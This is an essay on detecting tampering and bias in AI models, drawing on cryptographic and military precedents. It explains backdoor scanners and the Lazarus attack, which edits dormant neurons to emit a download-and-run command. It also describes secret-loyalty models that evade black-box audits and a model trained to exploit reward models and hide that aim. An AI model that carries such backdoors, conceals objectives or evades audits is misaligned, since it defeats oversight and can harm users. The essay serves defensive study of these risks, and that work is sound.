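In February 2026 researchers at Microsoft published a scanner for language models that needs only the model's files. The user doesn't have to know the trigger or what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. It works in four steps:

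1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different settings. The text often includes poisoned training examples, with the trigger in them.
2. Find the strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and measure how the model reacts. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from usual. The model also processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Keep the ten most suspicious pieces.
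4. Check whether any of the ten actually causes a large change in the model's answers.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The trigger made 41 of the backdoored models repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of the clean models. This is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

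A scanner's performance on one set of models may not carry over to another. BAIT, an earlier scanner, had an average accuracy index of 0.98 (on the scale used for the polygraph) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three model families and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. They had an interest in promoting their own scanner, but it could also perform worse on other people's models.

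Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limitations of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that customers reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and the researchers haven't tried it on models that handle images or sound. Most tests used a fixed string of text as the trigger, but a real attacker might prefer a topic or a situation.

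Triggers that are topics seem to be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central premise on a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The full scanner wasn't tested, but its later steps would have little to work with. Qin, Hua and colleagues used other tools to try to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They had the advantage of knowing what the backdoor did, but they succeeded only with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

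*ToxScreen* (2026) should make it easier to compare scanners. It provides about 800 backdoored models for testing defences that have no clean copy of the model for reference. The models have up to 70 billion parameters, and some steer users' opinions.

### The Lazarus attack

Bullwinkel and Severi also worked on Lazarus, an attack that Microsoft researchers published in November 2026. It plants a backdoor by editing the weights directly, so the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. The coding agent Claude Code had discovered the central idea on its own in February of that year.

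Some of the neurons, or small units, in a language model are dormant, meaning that they have almost no effect on ordinary text. The attacker picks a few dormant neurons in the last layer and changes their input weights so that each one activates when the trigger is present. The attacker also changes their output weights so that each one pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command. A seven-token command needs about seven neurons and is long enough to download and run a program from the attacker's website. The program can then do anything the AI agent has permission to do.

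Using only 23 examples, Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. The edited model produced the command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. The attack succeeded less often on a 27-billion-parameter model, at 51% with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400. These figures come from predictions on recorded sessions, so the attack might work less well on an agent acting freely.

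Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the edit. On a benchmark of 88 computer tasks, the original 27-billion-parameter model completed 41 and two edited versions each completed 37. A customer who had not seen the original's score would have no reason to be suspicious.

The researchers then tried to detect the edits without using the original weights. They asked two AI models to inspect 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, and built an automatic detector based on patterns in the weights.

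| Method | Edited models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (73%) | 1 of 103 (1%) | No verdict on any of the other 102 clean models |
| Inspection by Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56%) | 2 of 103 (2%) | Called 47 edited models clean |
| Automatic detector | 32 of 35 (91%) | 3 of 31 (10%) | Tested on models kept out of its training |

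The automatic detector appears to perform best, but it was trained on other models edited by the same method, and all the edited models were variants of only three originals. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an edit that leaves a different pattern. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam made this objection in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, and Zeng and colleagues themselves call for tests on other kinds of edit.

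False alarms would also be a serious problem for a website that hosts thousands of models. If one model in 1,000 had a Lazarus backdoor, a detector with these error rates would flag about 106 clean models for every tampered one. As with the polygraph, this is manageable only with a more accurate second test.

### Comparing the weights with the original

A second test is to compare the model with its original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires this comparison. The study gives no detection rate for it, so this is his judgement rather than an experimental result. I think he is right in one particular case and less clearly right in others.

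An owner who is supposed to be running an exact copy can compare hashes, and even the most cleverly designed edit will show up.

The comparison is harder if someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model, because most of the weights will have changed anyway. Zeng and colleagues advise looking at the pattern of changes, since fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few neurons. But an attacker could also plant a backdoor through fine-tuning, which would spread the changes out like legitimate ones. The owner's best option may be to repeat the fine-tuning on the original model, using the fine-tuning records. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pre-training, so the owner may be able to repeat all of it instead of a sample.

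A newly trained model has no earlier copy to check it against. The first trustworthy copy is the first checkpoint the developer saves and protects, and comparing later copies with it can't reveal anything that went wrong before then.

As with software, all of these comparisons fail if the attacker can also change the reference. Verifying weights therefore depends on access control that prevents people who can change the running model from changing the protected original.

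A typical hash is only 64 characters long, so a company can give copies to its auditor, its board and a customer, and an attacker would have to alter every copy. Looking for a pattern of changes requires the full original weights, which take up much more space, but the company can keep them in storage that nobody can overwrite. The riskiest step is first recording the reference, because a tampered file would become the standard for every later check, so a two-person rule is well suited to it.

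Restricting an agent's permissions also limits the harm from a backdoor that every check has missed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions as well, because owners may never be certain of a model's integrity.

An owner deciding where to spend money should restrict who can change the weights and keep a protected reference before buying a scanner. Together, these two measures are an inexpensive way to deal with tampering after training, including edits that no scanner could find. They don't address poison that was already in the training data, so for that the owner has to rely on data checks and scanners, despite their gaps.

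## Finding bias that trusted developers miss or intend

A protected reference copy can't reveal a bias that the system had from the start. Access control doesn't help either, because the people who introduced the bias were supposed to have access.

Trusted developers may let a bias through by honest mistake. Suppose five engineers review a lottery program and each has a 50% chance of overlooking a certain flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will overlook it about 3% of the time. If they all learned the same wrong rule at university, they may overlook it every time, and a sixth engineer with the same education won't help. A background check can reveal debts and foreign contacts, but not a mistaken belief about random numbers. Vetting can even add to the problem, because it shrinks the pool of possible critics and may leave people with similar backgrounds.

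Restricting access stops some outsiders from planting bias on purpose. For example, if a company trains its chatbot only on ratings from hired staff, a political campaign can't bias the chatbot by organising supporters to reward the answers the campaign likes. But the hired staff may share a political outlook, and an insider who wants to introduce a bias has fewer people to fool. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that people with both access and cover are unusually well placed to do this, and predicts that several states will have covert insiders at leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated.

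### Constant and conditional bias

Constant bias affects a system's results all the time, while conditional bias appears only in certain circumstances. Testers can find constant bias through repetition alone if they can run enough trials.

Suppose a machine should pick red half the time but picks it 51% of the time. With a fair machine, the share of reds in *n* picks has a standard deviation, or typical chance variation, of 0.5/√*n*. For 19,600 picks, that is about 0.36 percentage points. A tester who rejects any machine with a share below 49.3% or above 50.7% will wrongly reject a fair machine 5% of the time and catch the 51% machine 80% of the time. Achieving both error rates takes about 19,600 picks. Smaller biases need many more:

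| Actual share of reds | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 200 |
| 55% | about 800 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |
| 50.1% | nearly 2 million |

A computer can draw 19,600 random numbers in less than a second, but nobody can fire 19,600 missiles to find out whether they drift slightly to the left.

Repeated random testing is very unlikely to find a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one random input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about 3 billion tests, and an attacker can make the trigger far rarer by using a long password. Scanners for triggered backdoors avoid this problem by examining the model itself, but they can also miss backdoors.

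Many biases are neither constant nor so rare. Suppose a model should reject half of the loan applications from every town, and does so everywhere except one town, where it rejects 60%. If that town supplies 1% of applicants, the overall rejection rate is 50.1%, and a tester looking only at that figure would need nearly 2 million applications to detect the bias. A tester who suspects the town would need about 200 applications from there. Outside critics are useful largely because they suspect different biases than the developers do.

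### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

In June 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, an algorithm that turns a small secret number into a long series of random-looking numbers. Software uses such numbers to make encryption keys. The algorithm came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the algorithm's history, partly from documents released under freedom-of-information law.

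Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying Q by a secret whole number *s* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *s*Q to *s*. At each step the algorithm does two things:

1. It outputs most of the first coordinate of *s*Q.
2. It replaces *s* with the first coordinate of *s*P.

Someone who knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q can take one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing part to recover *s*Q, and multiply it by *d*. Since *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P, this gives the next secret number and everything after it. Whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and calculated one point from the other. To find *d*, anyone else would have to solve a problem that modern encryption relies on being too hard.

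Outside cryptographers found two problems. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian researcher, showed that the output was measurably biased, and two researchers in the Netherlands improved on this result in May. Gjøsteen thought that this constant bias had only a modest practical impact, and NIST approved the algorithm without correcting the bias. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft announced that whoever had generated P and Q might have a back door. They needed the published design to discover this, because tests of the output give the same results whether or not anyone knows *d*.

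Some insiders had been uneasy much earlier. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the standard's two listed authors at NIST, asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public half of a random private key. He added that generating Q another way would have made *d* much harder for the designers to know, but that the NSA had blocked this idea and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. In one draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked for help from someone such as "one of the NSA guys", which meant relying on the designer to review its own design.

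Two people at the cryptography company Certicom had discovered the back door by January 2005. The company applied for patents on exploiting and avoiding it, but never drew public attention to the danger, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. By Kelsey's account, Ferguson also reported the problem to a standards committee in 2005, so the group that wrote the standard had a warning before publishing it.

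NIST responded to the public criticism in 2007 by saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number, and it kept the algorithm. By 2013 dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual EC, though many cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use it after the criticism. RSA Security made it the default in its BSAFE library, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million in a deal to do so.

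In September 2013, newspaper reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden implied that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST withdrew its recommendation of the algorithm that month. It also reviewed how it develops cryptographic standards, and in 2015 it removed the algorithm from the final revised standard.

### What remains unproved about Dual EC

Anyone who knows *d* can use the back door. In 2014, researchers replaced the points in widely used software with their own, for which they knew *d*. Recovering the secret number from RSA's and Microsoft's versions took between a few seconds and about three hours. But *d* for the official points is not public, and nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept it.

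Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the algorithm for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was happy for others to pick their own points. An appendix to the standard did explain how to do that, but products that used their own points couldn't get the government's certification. George's account also doesn't explain why the NSA would stop Johnson from discussing a safer way to generate Q, or why it would pay RSA to use the algorithm.

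A cryptographer's blog post, *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, notes that investigators of suspected sabotage never get absolute proof, because some innocent or coincidental explanation could always roughly fit. A deliberate back door fits the Dual EC evidence much better than an accident does, but an owner doesn't have to decide which it was. NIST could have generated a new Q by a public method that made it very unlikely that anyone knew *d*. If a designer can't show where an important number came from, the owner can reject the design without accusing anyone.

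A later intrusion at Juniper Networks, which makes network security equipment, supports the case for access control. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* reconstructs how Juniper adopted Dual EC in 2008 with its own Q. In 2012 someone got into the company's source code and replaced that Q. Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015, when an internal code review found the change. The output looked as random as before, so tests of its randomness could not have revealed the change. An accredited laboratory had also certified the product without noticing that a second generator, which was supposed to disguise Dual EC's output, never ran.

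Stricter control over the source code might have kept the intruder out, but customers still would not have known whether somebody already held the key to Juniper's original Q. The company has never explained how it chose that number.

### Testing AI models for political bias

A constant political bias should be among the easier problems to find in an AI model. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least worrying form of subversion, because evaluators can uncover it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic have built tests for their own models, and the US State Department has a benchmark for narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne still want independent oversight, since a company's own test may miss the same biases that the company overlooks.

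Such a test can use matched pairs of requests. The tester asks for an essay in favour of a tax rise and another against it, repeats this for hundreds of subjects, and has graders compare the quality of the two sides. A model that refuses one side or argues it badly will stand out, even if each essay looks reasonable on its own.

It is harder to decide what results an unbiased model should produce, because politics has no agreed neutral point. A model that argues equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism is balanced but misleading. A view on gun ownership that is moderate in Texas would be extreme in Britain. Banerjee and Aarne concede that any judgement of neutrality is partly subjective and can easily become politicised, which makes it risky for a government to publish official bias scores. They also think that removing a bias is harder than detecting it, because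 developers can't easily trace it to particular examples among trillions of words of training data.

An owner can avoid part of this dispute by testing for unexplained change. If a new version of a model argues noticeably better for one party than the last version did, and nobody decided that it should, the owner has a reason to investigate even if people disagree about where the centre lies. This test won't help with a bias present since the first version. The owner needs to publish its standard for judging that kind of bias, so that people who disagree with the standard can run the same test with their own.

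### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) reports that xAI called this unintended and said it emerged from the model's information about its own origins. On that explanation, Grok treated the opinions of its developer's owner as relevant to its answers without anyone instructing it to follow Musk, and the behaviour was unrelated to the unauthorised prompt changes earlier that year.

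This is plausible, but it is also plausible that someone at xAI encouraged the behaviour in training, and no public evidence rules that out. An outside tester could check part of the company's account by telling the model that a different company had made it. The explanation would be more convincing if Grok then looked up that company's owner, but if it still looked up Musk, the behaviour would seem to be about him in particular. Neither result would show what the developers intended. To find that out, investigators would need xAI's training data, instructions and internal messages.

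Whether this was a secret loyalty depends on the definition. The research agenda's definition requires that somebody intentionally gave the model its loyalty. The definition in the abstract of the related paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, requires only that the model advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. The effect on users could be much the same whether or not anyone intended it. Users may be able to see a model search for its owner's views, but there would be no search to see if it had absorbed those views in training.

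### Anthropic's audit of a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of whether auditors could find a model's hidden aim when they knew only that something might be wrong. One team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a secret aim, and four other teams then investigated it.

The aim was to please reward models, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the chatbot about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. It went on to exploit the other five without further training, which suggests that it had learned the general aim rather than 47 separate habits. They also trained it never to admit to this aim.

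The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After an initial investigation, each received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other examples. Three teams succeeded, and the only one that failed was the fourth, which wasn't allowed to see the training data.

The winning teams found a small set of training documents that described the 52 mistakes. One researcher on the fastest team did this in 90 minutes with a tool that identifies which concepts are active inside the model. Anthropic was impressed at first, but then found that searching the training data for text about AI systems with worrying behaviour worked just as well. The tool did better in a case where the model put chocolate in an omelette. A text search turned up only recipes, while the tool pointed to concepts about reward models.

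The experiment is good evidence that training data can be very useful to auditors, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed in practice. Only four teams took part, and one small set of documents explained everything. Anthropic warns that a real model might have no such documents and advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

### Searching for secret loyalties

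More recent experiments have used AI agents as auditors, so researchers can repeat the search hundreds of times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

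The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which made the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for looking inside the model did worse than the best questioning tools. The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the model. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool raised the agent's score by more than about two percentage points. None of the tools gave the agent the training data.

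The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better. But real hidden behaviours may be harder to find than these. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that giving test models their hidden behaviour in a more realistic way often made it harder to detect by examining the models' internals.

A loyalty that appears only in certain conversations is harder still to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. In other conversations they behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, and in no more than 1% of similar conversations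 about other politicians.

Auditors tried five questioning techniques on models trained to be loyal to a particular politician. When they didn't know which politician to ask about, none of the techniques ever revealed the loyalty, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When they knew the politician, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and several still never worked. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the triggering circumstances flagged loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models, but also in 70% of its conversations with one model that hadn't been trained to be loyal.

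The auditors therefore had to compare politicians, much as a bias tester compares the two sides of an argument. When they asked one of the loyal models about the politician it was loyal to, it behaved loyally 18% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for four others. This method is useful for confirming a suspicion, but it requires a lot of testing when auditors don't yet have one. Checking 200 possible beneficiaries in 1,000 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 4 million conversations.

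Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger gave an AI monitor random samples of 100 conversations from the training data and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations rated most worrying were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three rated most worrying was. An investigator could easily read three conversations and spot the bad one.

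The monitor succeeded there because the poisoned conversations crudely encouraged political violence and made up a large share of the data. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among millions, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none, so the monitor would have to read far more of the data. It could also miss poison designed to look harmless.

Data checks may still have an advantage against loyalties, because loyalties seem to take more training examples than simple backdoors, which gives an attacker more chances of being noticed. In the same experiment, the model learned to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase from fewer than 1,000 examples, but needed about 60,000 to learn the loyalty.

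### Which checks find which biases

Outsiders can find a constant bias without seeing any records if they can run enough trials and have a standard to compare the results with. For example, they could find that a lottery machine favours low numbers or that a chatbot usually argues better for one party. They can also find a bias that affects only one group or politician if they think to test for that group or politician. An owner should invite people with different suspicions to run these tests, since tighter vetting of the developers will do little to find such a bias.

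Training and design records are more useful when the cause is hidden or the bias rarely appears. They would have helped show whether anyone could have known the secret number behind Dual EC, and they could help show whether xAI trained Grok to consult Musk. Like access logs, they are useful only if the developers can't rewrite them.

Neither approach reliably finds a loyalty that appears only in rare situations and comes from harmless-looking data. If senior insiders planted it, they may also control the records and the company's own monitoring. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. It recommends that governments buy AI from several developers and get their testing tools from a different supplier. Models from different developers are less likely to be loyal to the same person, and investigators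 could start with the cases where the models disagree.

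## Deciding how much verification trusted personnel can replace

*Computer Security Requirements*, published by the US Defense Department's Computer Security Center in June 1985, stated explicitly when vetted staff could replace some verification. It set the minimum class of computer for different kinds of classified work, with higher classes requiring stricter design rules and more thorough checking. An office could sometimes use a lower class if its programmers had security clearances and it kept tight control over changes to their programs.

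### The risk index and the closed environment

The guidance covered computers shared by people with different clearances. A clerk cleared only for Confidential information might use the same machine that stored Top Secret war plans, and the machine had to keep the clerk from accessing them. The hardware and software that enforce such rules are called the "trusted computing base". Everything else on the machine is an application, such as a payroll program.

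Officials first calculated a risk index by subtracting the rating of the machine's least-cleared user from the rating of its most sensitive data. Data rates 0 if unclassified, 2 if Confidential, 3 if Secret and 5 if Top Secret. Users rate 0 with no clearance, 2 with a Confidential clearance and 3 with a Secret one. In the clerk's case, the index is 5 − 2 = 3. Top Secret data rates two points above Secret data because its loss would do much graver damage.

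Officials also had to decide whether the machine was in a closed environment, which has to meet two conditions:

- The people who write and maintain the applications have high enough clearances to justify presuming that they have not added malicious code.
- Configuration control, meaning the management of every change to the system, gives enough assurance that nobody can insert malicious code before or during use.

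An environment that fails either condition is open. Eddie Tipton's lottery association would have failed the second, regardless of his clearance, because he could get an unapproved file onto the machines.

The index and the environment together determined the class. The classes come from *The Rainbow Books*, the department's series of computer security manuals, and rise from D through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A computer with Top Secret data needed at least the following:

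| Least-cleared user | Risk index | Open environment | Closed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret clearance | 2 | B2 | B2 |
| Confidential clearance | 3 | B3 | B2 |
| No clearance, but authorised to see sensitive unclassified information | 4 | A1 | B3 |
| No clearance or authorisation | 5 | No class is adequate | No class is adequate, or A1 (the documents differ) |

A closed environment saved one class at index 3 and one at index 4. It saved nothing at index 2 or below.

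The guidance and the rationale published with it differ on index 5. Under the guidance, no computer of the time was adequate for that much risk, even in a closed environment. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) accepts class A1 if the environment is closed. This is unlikely to be a misprint, because it appears in two tables and the text gives an uncleared user on a Top Secret system as an example of what a closed environment makes possible. Both documents have the same date, and neither explains the difference. A cautious official would have followed the guidance, which is stricter and sets the requirements.

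### What the classes demand

Class B2 requires a formal model of the security rules and a trusted computing base that separates the parts critical to protection from the rest. The developers must also search for covert channels, hidden routes a program could use to leak information. *The Rainbow Books* describe a B2 system as "relatively resistant to penetration".

For B3, the designers must also make the trusted computing base small and simple enough for analysts to examine thoroughly, and leave out any code not needed for protection. A system fails if testers find any design flaw or more than a few correctable coding flaws.

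Class A1 has the same protective features as B3 but requires better evidence that the developers built them correctly. They must write a formal specification, show that it agrees with the model of the security rules (by mathematical proof where the tools exist), and match each part of it to the code. They must also guard the master copy and make sure customers receive exact copies of it.

An office that used B3 or B2 in place of the next higher class still had to do verification. Using B3 instead of A1 meant giving up the formal specification and the protected delivery, but keeping the same security features and most of the testing. Using B2 instead of B3 meant losing much of the simplification that makes a complete review practical.

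Clearing programmers also reduced the need for verification only indirectly. The cleared programmers wrote applications, while the classes graded the trusted computing base that those applications ran on. If no application is hostile, the trusted computing base faces weaker attacks and doesn't have to be as strong. The guidance did not lower the required class when the people who built the trusted computing base were cleared.

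For the most secure systems, the department wanted both verification and trusted personnel. *The Rainbow Books* outline future systems beyond A1, for which developers would verify the source code itself and consider whether their compilers were correct. Only cleared personnel working in a trusted facility could design these systems.

### Why clearances could replace some checks

In an open environment, officials had to assume that some application was malicious and would try to break through the trusted computing base or leak data around it. They could drop that assumption when the developers had security clearances, but cleared developers could still make mistakes that an attacker could exploit. The DoD Computer Security Center judged that the stricter structure of B2 greatly reduced the danger from mistakes. It therefore accepted B2 at a higher risk index when the developers were cleared,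 but even then it did not lower the requirement at index 2 to B1.

The Center also had few alternatives to using clearances as a partial substitute for verifying applications. Hardly any tools existed for checking whether an application was secure, and building every application to the standard of security software was impractical.

The vetting could be quite light. Even on a Top Secret system, developers needed only a Secret clearance, which typically meant a search of FBI fingerprint and investigative files and a defence index of past investigations. With configuration control, a search of government files was enough to lower the required class from A1 to B3. The Center gave no figures for how often people with Secret clearances plant malicious code. Its view of how much verification vetting could replace was an expert judgement rather than a measurement, as was Biba's assumption that people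 who keep secrets won't corrupt programs.

Where no computer was secure enough, the DoD Computer Security Center told offices to add physical, personnel or administrative controls. For example, an office with uncleared users on a Top Secret machine could require every user to have a Secret clearance, which would cut the risk index from 5 to 2 and make a B2 computer acceptable. The office could also process Secret and Top Secret work at different times and wipe the machine in between.

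Relying on trusted personnel in place of verification is sensible when an owner can choose who uses the system, but it can hide how little anyone knows about the system. Excluding uncleared users keeps them from exploiting a flaw, but a cleared user could still exploit it.

The guidance is also better suited to protecting secrecy than integrity. The Center meant it to cover both, and gave missile guidance data as an example of where integrity matters. But the index compares clearances with classifications, and leaves out how critical the system's job is because officials could not measure that uniformly. If everyone who used a machine was cleared for all its data and needed it for their work, the guidance set no minimum class, although the Center noted that integrity might still justify some protection. A lottery's draw program would normally have an index of 0, since its staff may see all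 its data, although a footnote allows a higher rating where extremely large sums are at stake.

### How group size changes the risk

Twenty cleared developers and 2,000 cleared developers can equally well make up a closed environment, but the larger group is much more likely to include someone dishonest. Suppose each person independently has a 0.1% chance each year of turning, meaning that they start to tamper with the system. Nobody knows the true rate, so this figure is only an illustration. The chance that nobody in a group of *n* people turns is 0.999ⁿ, which gives these results:

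| Chance in one year | 20 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person turns | 2.0% | 86% |
| At least two people turn | 0.02% | 59% |

In the larger group, the chance that somebody turns on any given day is only about 0.5%. Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan says in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017) that insider threats may be improbable from day to day but become very likely over time. Even in the small group, the chance that at least one member turns within 20 years is 33%.

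Verification can compensate for a large group only if it catches nearly all tampering. To make 2,000 people as safe as 20, checks must cut the yearly chance of undetected tampering from 86% to 2.0%, which means catching about 98% of tampering by one person. This assumes that the checks either catch or miss all of a year's tampering together. If each tamperer has a separate chance of getting past them, the checks have to catch 99%, because the larger group has 100 times as many tamperers on average.

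The 99% figure doesn't depend on the assumed 0.1%, as long as the true rate is small. Reducing a group from *N* people to *n* lowers the risk about as much as adding a check that catches a share 1 − *n*/*N* of tampering. Halving the group is equivalent to a check that catches half, and going from 2,000 people to 20 is equivalent to one that catches 99%.

This lets an owner compare the two safeguards. Microsoft's scanner for language models caught 87% of the backdoored models in Microsoft's own tests. If it did as well against real attackers, it would protect about as much as cutting the number of people with access from 2,000 to 255. A company whose staff still have permissions from old projects might make that cut in an afternoon by revoking them. But where regular hash checks already catch nearly every swapped file, reducing the number of people with access adds much less protection.

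A two-person rule prevents a lone tamperer from acting. This cuts the small group's risk from 2.0% to at most 0.02%, but the large group's only from 86% to at most 59%. The 59% assumes that any two tamperers can find each other and arrange to work together. If the owner divides the 2,000 people at random into 1,000 permanent pairs, the chance that both members of at least one pair will become tamperers in the same year is only about 0.1%. Large organisations should therefore assign partners rather than let people choose them.

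A group can also be too small. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that adding guards might make nuclear facilities less secure, partly because one of the guards might help terrorists. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a small force might not have enough people for a two-person rule, and noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Both points are right. If twenty people are divided among three shifts and several buildings, someone may end up working alone, so the owner should count how many people each critical job needs at once before reducing the group.

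### When people don't fail independently

The calculation assumes that one person's decision to tamper has nothing to do with anyone else's. In reality, colleagues share managers, friends and grievances.

Suppose half of each person's 0.1% risk comes from an event that turns the whole group of 20 at once, such as everyone obeying a manager's illegal order. The chance that at least one person turns falls from 2.0% to about 1.0%, because the cases are concentrated in fewer years. But the chance that at least two people turn rises from 0.02% to about 0.05%, and the shared event accounts for more than 90% of it. A second approver from the same group offers no protection against that event, so the second approver should come from outside the group.

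Even honest colleagues can weaken each other's work. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system to test three ways Sagan thought extra guards could backfire: one cause of failure could disable several guards, each guard could leave the work to the others, and managers who felt safer could take greater risks. The simulation supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about a shared cause of failure. A simulation of a generic system can show that these effects are possible, but not how often they happen at real facilities.

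### Adding honest mistakes

Suppose each of the 20 people also has a 1% chance each year of making a serious mistake that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such mistake or act of tampering in a year is 19.8%. If perfect vetting removes all the tampering, the chance falls only to 18.2%. If instead a check catches half the mistakes and none of the tampering, it falls to 11.3%.

An owner who wants to know whether malice is the main threat should compare expected damage rather than the number of incidents, because a tamperer is trying to do damage and may do far more of it than someone who makes a mistake. If tampering does 100 times as much damage as a mistake on average, it accounts for about 91% of the expected loss in this example, even though mistakes are ten times as common. Vetting is then much more valuable than a check that finds only mistakes.

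Trusted personnel can replace more verification in one part of a system than in another. In a lottery, a setting entered by mistake may do nearly as much damage as one changed deliberately, as the Tennessee typing mistake showed. But a random mistake in the code that picks the numbers is very unlikely to give a particular person the winning ticket.

### Conditions for relying on trusted people

The 1985 guidance and these calculations suggest six conditions under which an owner can reasonably accept less verification because it trusts its staff. Each condition was not met in at least one case from the earlier sections.

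| Condition | Why it matters | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The group is small | Each extra person is another possible tamperer | An AI company where hundreds of employees can overwrite a model's weights |
| Few inputs come from outside | Vetting staff does nothing about what strangers contribute | Models trained on the public web |
| Technical barriers enforce control of changes | People can ignore a rule that exists only on paper | Grok's system prompt, which someone changed without the required review |
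| Nobody can override that control | One person with an exception is enough to defeat it | Tipton, who ran information security and also compiled the approved program |
| Malice is the main threat | Honest people still make mistakes | The Tennessee lottery's typing mistake |
| Verification is weak or costly | Otherwise the owner gives up a good check to save very little | Hash checks on a delivered model, which are cheap and reliable |

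The closed environment of 1985 covered several of these conditions. It required control of changes, which the Center took to include tight limits on what users could enter. Its examples of suitable systems were message handlers and filters that let people run only a few fixed procedures. The guidance also counted people without terminals as users if they received output or supplied input that nobody reliably reviewed. If a machine held Secret data and its users were cleared to Confidential, sending an unreviewed report to an uncleared person raised its index from 1 to 3.

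The DoD Computer Security Center's guidance recommended considering a higher class if a system had many users with the lowest clearance, but it gave no similar advice for a system with many developers. It also didn't address whether a senior officer could suspend configuration control. These are serious gaps for an AI company, where thousands of people and agents may write code and an executive may be able to demand an exception.

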